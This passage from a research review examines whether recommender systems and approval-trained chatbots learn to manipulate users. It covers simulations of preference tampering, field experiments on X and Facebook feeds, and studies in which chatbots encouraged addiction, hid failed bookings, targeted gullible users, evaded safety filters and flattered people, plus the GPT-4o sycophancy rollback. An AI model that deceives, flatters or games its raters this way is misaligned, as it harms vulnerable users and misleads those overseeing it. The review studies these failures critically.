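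Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* from a system if the system would not learn the rewarding behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training. Whether an incentive stays hidden depends on the training method as well as the objective. They built two very simple tests of this.

In one test, a program predicts two random numbers at every step and is scored on its squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step, so it lowers the total expected error over two steps if that variance is above 0.25. A program that does this fails the test.

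The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the program plays against its own previous move. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The training counts only the current step's reward, so the program should learn to defect.

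With ordinary training, programs almost never acted on the hidden incentive in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many copies of a program learn side by side and, at regular intervals, copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. With this method, the programs often acted on the incentive, especially when there were many copies and the intervals were short. Each copy still learned only from its immediate score, but selection favoured copies whose earlier actions had raised their later scores.

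Even without selection, training on immediate rewards alone didn't always produce short-sighted behavior. The researchers tried Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the program still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. This happened because it mostly repeated its previous move. When it cooperated, it had usually cooperated the step before and so received 0, and when it defected, it had usually defected the step before and so received −0.5. The program credited the current move with a reward that resulted from the previous one. A company that rewards its feed only for the next click therefore can't be sure that the feed will behave as if later clicks didn't matter.

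Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Its simulated users come in several types, which differ in what they click on and how loyal they are. By assumption, users become more interested in any topic the recommender puts at the top, and types that like the top article use the service more. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Over 20 trials, networks trained with selection among 20 copies became accurate sooner than networks trained without it, and changed their users' interests faster and further. The audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

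Users change in this simulation under any recommender, so it can only measure how much the training method adds. The method added change only in networks that were more than 60% accurate. At low accuracy, selection was associated with smaller changes in users. Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each copy to a different environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news service.

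### Polarising users to please them later

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term *user tampering* for a recommender manipulating a user's opinions as part of a policy for getting more engagement in the long run. Formally, a recommender exploits tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. This definition is close to the tests for intention in the previous sections, but it applies to the result of training.

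In their simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. One of the five users is strongly left-wing and begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. When the recommender shows a user an article from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75%.

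Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with a basic version of Q-learning, because it provably converges on the best policy. They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. For about the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training data. It did not use this strategy on the centrist user, whose preferences it couldn't change.

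A rough calculation shows how the strategy can increase clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles bring the strongly left-wing user to the 75% limit, and 15 left-wing articles follow. The expected number of clicks is 8 × 0.10 + 15 × 0.75, or about 12. If all 23 articles had been left-wing and her tastes had stayed the same, she would have clicked on about 9.

But the experiment doesn't show how much of the recommender's success came from tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with random recommendations and with a simple rule that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then always picks the source with the best average so far. The rule earned about as many clicks as the trained recommender. They find this worrying because training led to tampering even though a policy that wasn't designed to tamper did about as well. However, about a third of the rule's random articles also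 come from the opposing side, so it polarises users by accident and then gets more clicks as a result. A better comparison would be a recommender trained only for the next click, or one trained on users whose opinions never change, which is what their own definition calls for.

The result also depends on the assumption that articles from the other side make people more partisan, which Kasirzadeh and Evans took from an experiment on social media users by Bail and colleagues. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that large field experiments meant to reduce polarisation, for example by showing people more from the other party, have found both decreases and increases. If real users became more moderate instead, the recommender would lose clicks by showing right-wing articles and gain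 nothing in return.

### Estimating a shift before release

In both of these simulations, the researchers wrote the rule for how users change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose learning this rule from a platform's own records. Designers could then predict how a new recommender would change users before releasing it.

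At each step $t$, the recommender shows the user a list of items $s_t$ and she picks one, $x_t$. A list of numbers $u_t$ describes her preferences at that step, and an item's value to her is $u_t^\top x_t$, which is high when the item's features match her preferences. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method needs a *choice model*, an assumed rule that links preferences to choices. Carroll and colleagues assume that the probability of a user picking an item rises exponentially with its value to her.

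The procedure then has three steps.

**Learning how preferences move.** A neural network reads the lists a user has seen and the choices she has made, and outputs a probability for each set of preferences she might have next. The choice model turns this into a prediction of her next choice:

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid s_{0:t+1},x_{0:t})=\sum_{u_{t+1}}P(x_{t+1}\mid u_{t+1},s_{t+1})\,P(u_{t+1}\mid s_{0:t},x_{0:t}).$$

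Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices in the records. If what people see changes what they want, the network has to model that change to predict well.

To predict the effect of a new recommender, the analyst gives the network a real user's history, draws a list from the new recommender, draws the user's choice from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats. Many runs for many users give an estimate of the preferences that the new recommender would produce. The network wasn't trained on histories like these, so its training records should come from many different recommenders.

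**Comparing the shift with an acceptable one.** The analyst chooses preferences $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ that would be unproblematic and calculates

$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the new recommender. The first term is the value of the chosen items to the user as she has become. The second is the value of the same items to the person she would acceptably have been. $D$ is large if the recommender serves only the person it has created. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random. They call the second baseline "natural preference shifts".

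Designers can also train a recommender to avoid large shifts by rewarding it for the items' value under the user's current preferences as well as both baselines.

Carroll and colleagues simulated users so that they could check the method against preferences they already knew. They borrowed a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Users with some preferences choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The records contained 10,000 sessions of ten steps each. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises its reward one step at a time, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise reward over the whole session. The scores below come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

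| Recommender | Value to users as they became (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, rewarded for small shifts | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, rewarded for small shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

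Long-horizon training raised engagement by 31%, but the recommender showed users items that had no value to them by their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. Rewarding the long-horizon recommender for keeping these shifts small solved most of the problem but reduced its engagement by about 30%, to below that of the short-sighted one. A company that earns its money from engagement might disagree with Carroll and colleagues, who call this reduction slight.

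Real designers would have to rely on the learned network, which was less accurate. For the ordinary long-horizon recommender, the true gap between engagement and value measured by users' initial preferences was 7.57, but the network's estimate was 4.30. The network still ranked the recommenders with the extra reward above those without it. Designers may therefore be able to use the method to identify the worse of two recommenders, but it could badly underestimate how far users would move, even in a simulation where it was given the choice rule.

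We also can't estimate from these results how often real recommenders learn to shift preferences. Carroll and colleagues say they deliberately chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to do so.

### Who sets the baseline?

Carroll and colleagues used the random feed as a stand-in for how a person's preferences would develop if she had access to all content and could take it all in. The random feed isn't neutral, because in their simulation it also shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders.

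Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when a system can change the criteria people use to judge it. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a single fixed reward function. In their model, a person's reward function depends on her state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially wants it never to show him any, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If he became one, he would want the system always to show them, even if he later stopped believing. The first exposure scores −100, because the original Bob rates it, and each later one scores +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement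 use roughly this standard, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible states of mind, when the system can move her from the first to the second but not back. If her long-run average rating would be higher in the second state, a system that maximizes the sum of her ratings will move her there, provided it plans far enough ahead. This holds however unpleasant the change is, because she goes through it only once and the higher ratings continue.

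Using the initial reward function protects Bob's original preferences. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company measures his preferences, a system that serves them will keep him a conspiracy theorist, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. This standard also doesn't always remove the incentive to change people. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition will make him a poet and keep him one. The frozen user model in the previous section would have the same problem.

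The paper compares eight standards for judging a system's policy. Some use the reward function the person has at the end of the interaction, some use the one she would have had without the system, and some use one that the designer considers correct. Each standard either rewards some influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. The most cautious one allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the system's absence. In Bob's case, the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

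Planning over a shorter period removes some of a system's incentives to influence people, but it also means the system doesn't account for long-term harms. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust the feed less later, so only a system that plans over a short period has an incentive to show it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods.

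Mathematics alone can't determine which baseline is right. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story behind an example, while keeping all the numbers the same, can make the influence seem desirable. In practice, the company chooses a baseline when it decides what to reward, often without noticing. Someone who only wants to measure influence has an easier task, because she can report the shift relative to several baselines. The most useful baselines are alternatives that people could really have, such as a chronological feed, and most of the field experiments make this kind of comparison.

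### What feeds do to real people

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to switch Facebook and Instagram users from the normal ranking to a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Piccardi and colleagues report that this work found no evidence of an effect on polarisation or political attitudes. According to We Demain's *Algorithme de X*, on Facebook engagement fell and the content changed, but opinions remained stable. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes a related experiment in which Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much people saw from like-minded sources and also found no measurable change in attitudes.

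An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, had a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador*, 4,965 people completed the study; 76% of them had used the algorithmic feed beforehand, and more than 85% said they stayed on their assigned feed.

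People who switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed became more engaged and more conservative on current issues. The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing* reports that they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. The algorithm raised the share of right-leaning posts in the feed by 2.9 points. The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with or how hostile they were to the other side.

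On X, switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. This may help explain the results from Meta, where Guess and colleagues also switched the algorithm off for people who were already using it.

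Piccardi and colleagues left X's algorithm in place and used a browser extension to reorder its posts. They looked for posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants, and the first three days were for baseline measurements. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees.

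One treatment moved the hostile posts far down the feed and cut exposure by 91%. Participants' feelings became 2.1 degrees warmer than those of a control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). The other treatment raised exposure by 23%, and feelings became 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with about three years of change in American society. The intervals only just exclude zero, but the opposite treatments had opposite effects, and surveys inside the feed gave similar results. Most participants (74%) noticed no change to their experience of X, so they are unlikely to have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

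Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm selects with the newest tweets from accounts users follow. Over about two weeks in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets of each kind for each of 806 users, who rated them in random order. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about that side (0.17). Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. Because users were reacting to individual tweets, the study doesn't show whether the algorithm had any lasting effect on their attitudes.

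Some comparisons are more favourable to the algorithm. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) reports that Twitter's algorithmic timeline contained less news than the chronological one, but the news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. Alternative rankings may also improve on the existing ones. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a large field experiment with five alternative rankings, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. It reports significant effects on polarisation, positive user experiences and time spent on the platform.

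Much of the evidence about YouTube comes from observing what people watch and what the site recommends. Studies summarised by Milli and colleagues found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Researchers had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led users to extreme videos step by step. The later findings suggest that many of the people who reached extreme channels were already looking for such content, but they don't show how the recommendations affected the rest.

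### Did the algorithm learn it?

A feed could make people more conservative for several reasons. Its algorithm may have learned to do so because conservative users are more profitable. The algorithm may instead promote conservative posts because its existing users click on them, in which case the change in opinion is a side effect. Or the company's engineers may have favoured such posts for other reasons. The participants in the X experiment would have changed in the same way in each case, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

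| Study | Can it show that feeds change real people's attitudes? | Can it show that an algorithm learned to change people because it pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Evans, Carroll and colleagues | No, the users are simulated | Partly, but only for simulated users who reward it |
| Guess and colleagues (Facebook and Instagram) | Yes, for switching the ranking off | No |
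| Gauthier and colleagues | Yes, for switching it on or off | No |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Yes, for one kind of post | No, the researchers chose the order |
| Milli and colleagues | Only immediate reactions | No |

Milli and colleagues report that in April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replies and retweets. As described, this ranking resembles the next-click feed in section 1, whose score doesn't improve when its users change. But Milli and colleagues also note that platforms run experiments to find the ranking algorithms that best keep users coming back. Repeatedly keeping the winner resembles the population-based training that exposed hidden incentives in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues. If one version kept users by changing them, a company could select it without knowing why it won. This evidence is indirect because it relies on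 an analogy, and none of these field experiments tests it.

Some companies have also used long-horizon training directly. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that YouTube, Meta and others had led work on reinforcement learning for recommenders, with significant gains in real-world performance. Long-horizon training caused the largest shifts in their simulation, but whether it shifts real users in the same way depends on whether changed users are worth more to the platform.

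Piccardi and colleagues found no evidence that hostility increases engagement within a week. Neither treatment significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked or reshared posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. The differences were mostly in the direction expected if hostility does increase engagement, and a larger study might detect a small effect. A large platform could also learn from differences too small for this experiment to find.

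A platform could test for learned influence much more directly. It could train one recommender to get the next click and another to get the most clicks over several months, assign users to them at random, and compare how the users' preferences change. It could then show both groups the same posts. If users of the long-horizon recommender had changed more and now clicked more on those posts, the longer horizon would be the likely reason their preferences had changed in ways that increase clicks. Outside researchers can't run this test because a browser extension lets them rearrange a feed but not retrain the platform's algorithm.

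### Slow change

An experiment that lasts a few weeks can only detect changes that are large enough to measure by then, so the null results don't rule out that feeds change people slowly. Suppose a feed made people's feelings towards the other party colder by 0.2 degrees a week. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues had a margin of error of about two degrees, so it couldn't have detected one week of this change. After a year at the same rate, the change would be about 10 degrees, roughly four times the effect they found.

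The null results do limit how fast the change can be. If an experiment with the same margin of error found no effect after seven weeks, a steady drift of much more than 0.3 degrees a week would be unlikely. Small effects also may not add up. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts made people angrier and sadder while they were using the feed, but the effect was no longer significant in the survey afterwards. Opinions might also shift at first and then level off.

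Some attitudes probably change more slowly than others. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X experiment's researchers works, suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. That would explain why people's views of the Ukrainian president changed during the seven weeks but their party identity didn't. But party identity would also have stayed the same if feeds didn't affect it at all, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

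Longer experiments of the same kind would still miss some effects. Most participants in the X experiment had already used the algorithmic feed, so any influence it had in their first months on the site came before the researchers' first survey. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who write posts learn from the ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. Users with a chronological feed read posts by the same writers, so comparing the two groups would miss this effect too. To measure it, researchers would have to randomise whole communities whose members mostly read each other's posts. They would also have to start when people open their accounts to catch the early influence.

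## Do language models trained on human approval learn to manipulate?

Outside researchers can't retrain a social media platform's algorithm, but they can download a small language model and train it themselves. In experiments with simulated users, models trained this way learned to lie and encourage harmful behaviour when that earned better ratings. Companies also train chatbots on real users' reactions, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

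### How a misleading answer earns a better rating

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which section 1 introduced, raters usually compare two answers to the same message. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, used a common type of reward function for Meta's chatbots. It gives every answer a score and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

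$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The best-fitting scores then put the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and further training makes the model more likely to give it. The scores reflect which answer raters preferred, but not why.

Developers can also train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users, which cost nothing to collect, or on ratings from simulated users. A simulated user is usually another language model instructed to play a person and rate the answers.

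*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why people approve of bad answers. People like answers that agree with them, rate answers before the consequences occur, and can't see everything a chatbot does.

A system could also change what its raters want, as in the example of Bob in the previous section. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a short theoretical essay, proposes detecting this by altering the AI's objective slightly and checking whether people end up wanting something different. But the test fails if the AI makes people agree to anything it suggests, because such people are useful to it under almost any objective. Williams and colleagues study a less drastic behaviour they call *feedback gaming*, in which the model exploits the way users already rate, without necessarily changing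 what they want in any lasting way.

### Chatbots that learned to please simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. They trained it separately on four kinds of conversation:

- **Therapy talk:** The user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking, and gives good ratings to answers that encourage it.
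- **Booking assistance:** The chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- **Action advice:** The user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as trying cigarettes. If she does it, she enjoys it and rates the rest of the conversation more highly.
- **Political questions:** The user's question gives away her political opinion.

A second language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more answers like the first group and fewer like the second, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

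Before training, the chatbot mostly behaved well, except in some action advice. Within a few rounds of training, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. In one therapy conversation, it praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets, and told her how to avoid being noticed. When a booking failed, it claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In action advice, it left out the risks, and users chose the harmful action much more often. In political conversations, it came to agree with even the most extreme views.

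The chatbot never saw the same opening message twice, so it must have learned general habits. A model trained only on action advice also lied about bookings. Three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, became more harmful under the same training.

Some of this behaviour depended heavily on the set-up. The booking tool always failed, and its error message included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which may have encouraged the chatbot to talk users out of their plans. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their environments are unrealistic. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it does.

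### Targeting 2% of users

Few real people would approve of a therapist encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Only some were *gameable*, meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others properly. It identified the gameable users from notes on their character, which described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

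An example with invented numbers shows why targeting pays. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and good advice 7. If 2% of users are gameable, the average ratings are:

- Good advice for everyone: 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 7 = 6.96
- Encouragement for everyone: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14
- Encouragement for gameable users only: 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 = 7.04

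The third policy is the best, but the company would see average satisfaction rise by only about 1% and couldn't tell from the average where the rise came from.

The policy also depends on how well the chatbot can recognise gameable users. If it estimates that a user is gameable with probability *p*, encouragement has the higher expected rating when 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 5*p* + 7(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 5/9. If half of all users are gameable, a clue reaches this threshold when it is 1.25 times as common among gameable users as among others. If only 2% are gameable, the clue has to be about 61 times as common.

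Williams and colleagues tested several less explicit clues. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use this difference even faster than the notes about gullibility. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could learn about a user only through conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. But half the users in these tests were gameable, so the tests don't show that a weak clue would be enough if vulnerable users were rare.

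### Safeguards and tests that failed

The researchers added ordinary safety examples to the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up three quarters of the data. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This filter often helped, but no version of it worked in every setting. In booking assistance, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. The filter missed this even though it was shown the errors and told that hiding them was deceptive.

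Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples improved the therapy chatbot's scores, but the chatbot remained harmful. A good score on a general test is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't manipulate anyone, because the test may not include the kind of user who triggers the behaviour.

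Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering. It usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. In one case, it wrote that it had to validate a methamphetamine user's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". This looks like the intention some definitions of manipulation require, but the researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. Their instructions also pressed the chatbot to keep looking for deeper motives, which may have led it to invent some.

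### Competing for customers, voters and clicks

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the simulated users rewarded harmful answers fairly directly. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded models only for being more popular than a competitor. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

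El and Zou had GPT-4o-mini play an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two texts, commented on them and chose one. They trained some models to imitate the winning texts and others with a method called text feedback, which also teaches the model to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked texts about new products, candidates and stories for misleading content. The results for text feedback are below, where a gain of 5 points means that the trained model won 55% of its contests with the untrained one.

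| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's summary is more dramatic. It reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. The method with the larger sales gain, 6.3%, increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. Some of the errors were also small, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the news story said at least 78.

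False claims can explain only a small part of the gain in sales, unless the checker missed many of them. It found misrepresentation in 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches. Even if all of those pitches had won, instead of half, they would have added only 1.3 of the 5.9 points. Most of the gain would then have come from other changes to the text, which could be honest improvements or subtler kinds of manipulation.

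El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. The models still won more often, and misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still increased. But election disinformation stayed the same on average, and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly less common. Populist language isn't necessarily manipulation, because it can reflect what voters think.

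### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

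The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't include an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as the standard tests that Williams and colleagues used. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' reactions. User approval may have caused the problem, and OpenAI also used it as part of the evidence that the model was ready.

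In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This may discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but the recommender simulations in the previous section suggest that rewarding long-term results can also give a system a stronger incentive to change what its users want.

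### Is flattery manipulation?

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it agrees with or flatters its users too much. Praise for a good essay is accurate feedback, but praise that the model would give to any essay meets Klenk's criterion for manipulation, because the model doesn't choose it to reveal reasons to the user. Such praise also meets the definition by El-Sayed and colleagues if it exploits people's wish to be right and is likely to make their decisions worse. Definitions that require intent are harder to satisfy, because a model may have picked up flattery from the text it learned to imitate. Williams and colleagues note that researchers don't know how much sycophancy comes from training on approval.

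The evidence on whether users notice flattery is mixed. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others, by 2.3 standard deviations. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), which studied novices solving problems, the vast majority of participants couldn't tell a sycophantic chatbot from another one. The first study asked people to rate sycophancy, while the second asked whether they had noticed any difference, so people may recognise flattery when they look for it but overlook it while working. Even users who recognise flattery may not know that it affects their judgement.

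*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) provides the best evidence of such an effect. It found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

An earlier version of the work, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two of the experiments in detail. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which most observers thought that one person was in the wrong. They imagined being that person and read an AI's reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The differences between people who received sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

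| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Own conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects hardly changed when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. Flattery may therefore work on most people, whereas in the simulations only gameable users rewarded harmful advice. Participants also rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on these ratings would reward answers that made people's judgement worse.

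These two experiments compared a flattering chatbot with one that didn't flatter, so the second chatbot may have caused part of the difference by making people more conciliatory. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) can separate the two effects because its participants make some decisions after talking to an ordinary chatbot, some after talking to a more sycophantic one, and some without any chatbot. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions, not whether they later apologised.

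Flattery may also make people too sure of themselves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work by Rathje and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that sycophantic models increase users' confidence. In its own experiment, 557 people try to discover a hidden rule, so it can test whether growing confidence is justified. In extreme cases, flattery may contribute to delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that in 37.5% of the chatbot messages in its sample, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. But the logs come from conversations in which something had gone wrong, and they can't show whether the flattery caused the delusions or only accompanied them.

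### Are simulated users too easy to fool?

The training experiments used language models to play the users, so their results may not hold for people. Williams and colleagues mostly used the same model as both chatbot and user, so the chatbot may have learned to exploit quirks of the model that people don't share. A simulated customer can't look up whether a watch case is made of silicone, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims.

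Research on simulated users partly supports this objection. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) finds that training a simulator to match the content of real replies doesn't necessarily make it harder to tell from a person. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains agents on simulated users but doesn't test whether its results carry over to people. It warns that simulators built from different models may share the same biases, and that higher rewards don't guarantee that users benefit, particularly in persuasion.

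El and Zou checked one result with people. Participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%, so the simulation predicted people's preferences quite well. But because few of the pitches contained false claims, the result doesn't show that participants were deceived by them.

Other evidence suggests that real people do reward some manipulation. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues gave better ratings to flattery that distorted their judgement. Neither study shows that people reward encouragement of drug use or theft as reliably as the simulated users did.

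Simulators are also becoming more realistic. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a simulator on large records of real engagement, then uses it to train other models. The simulator predicts people's behavior better when it is given more of their history, up to 150 past interactions. Better predictions would reduce the gap between simulated and real users, but a simulator that accurately copies vulnerable people would also reward whatever tactics work on them.

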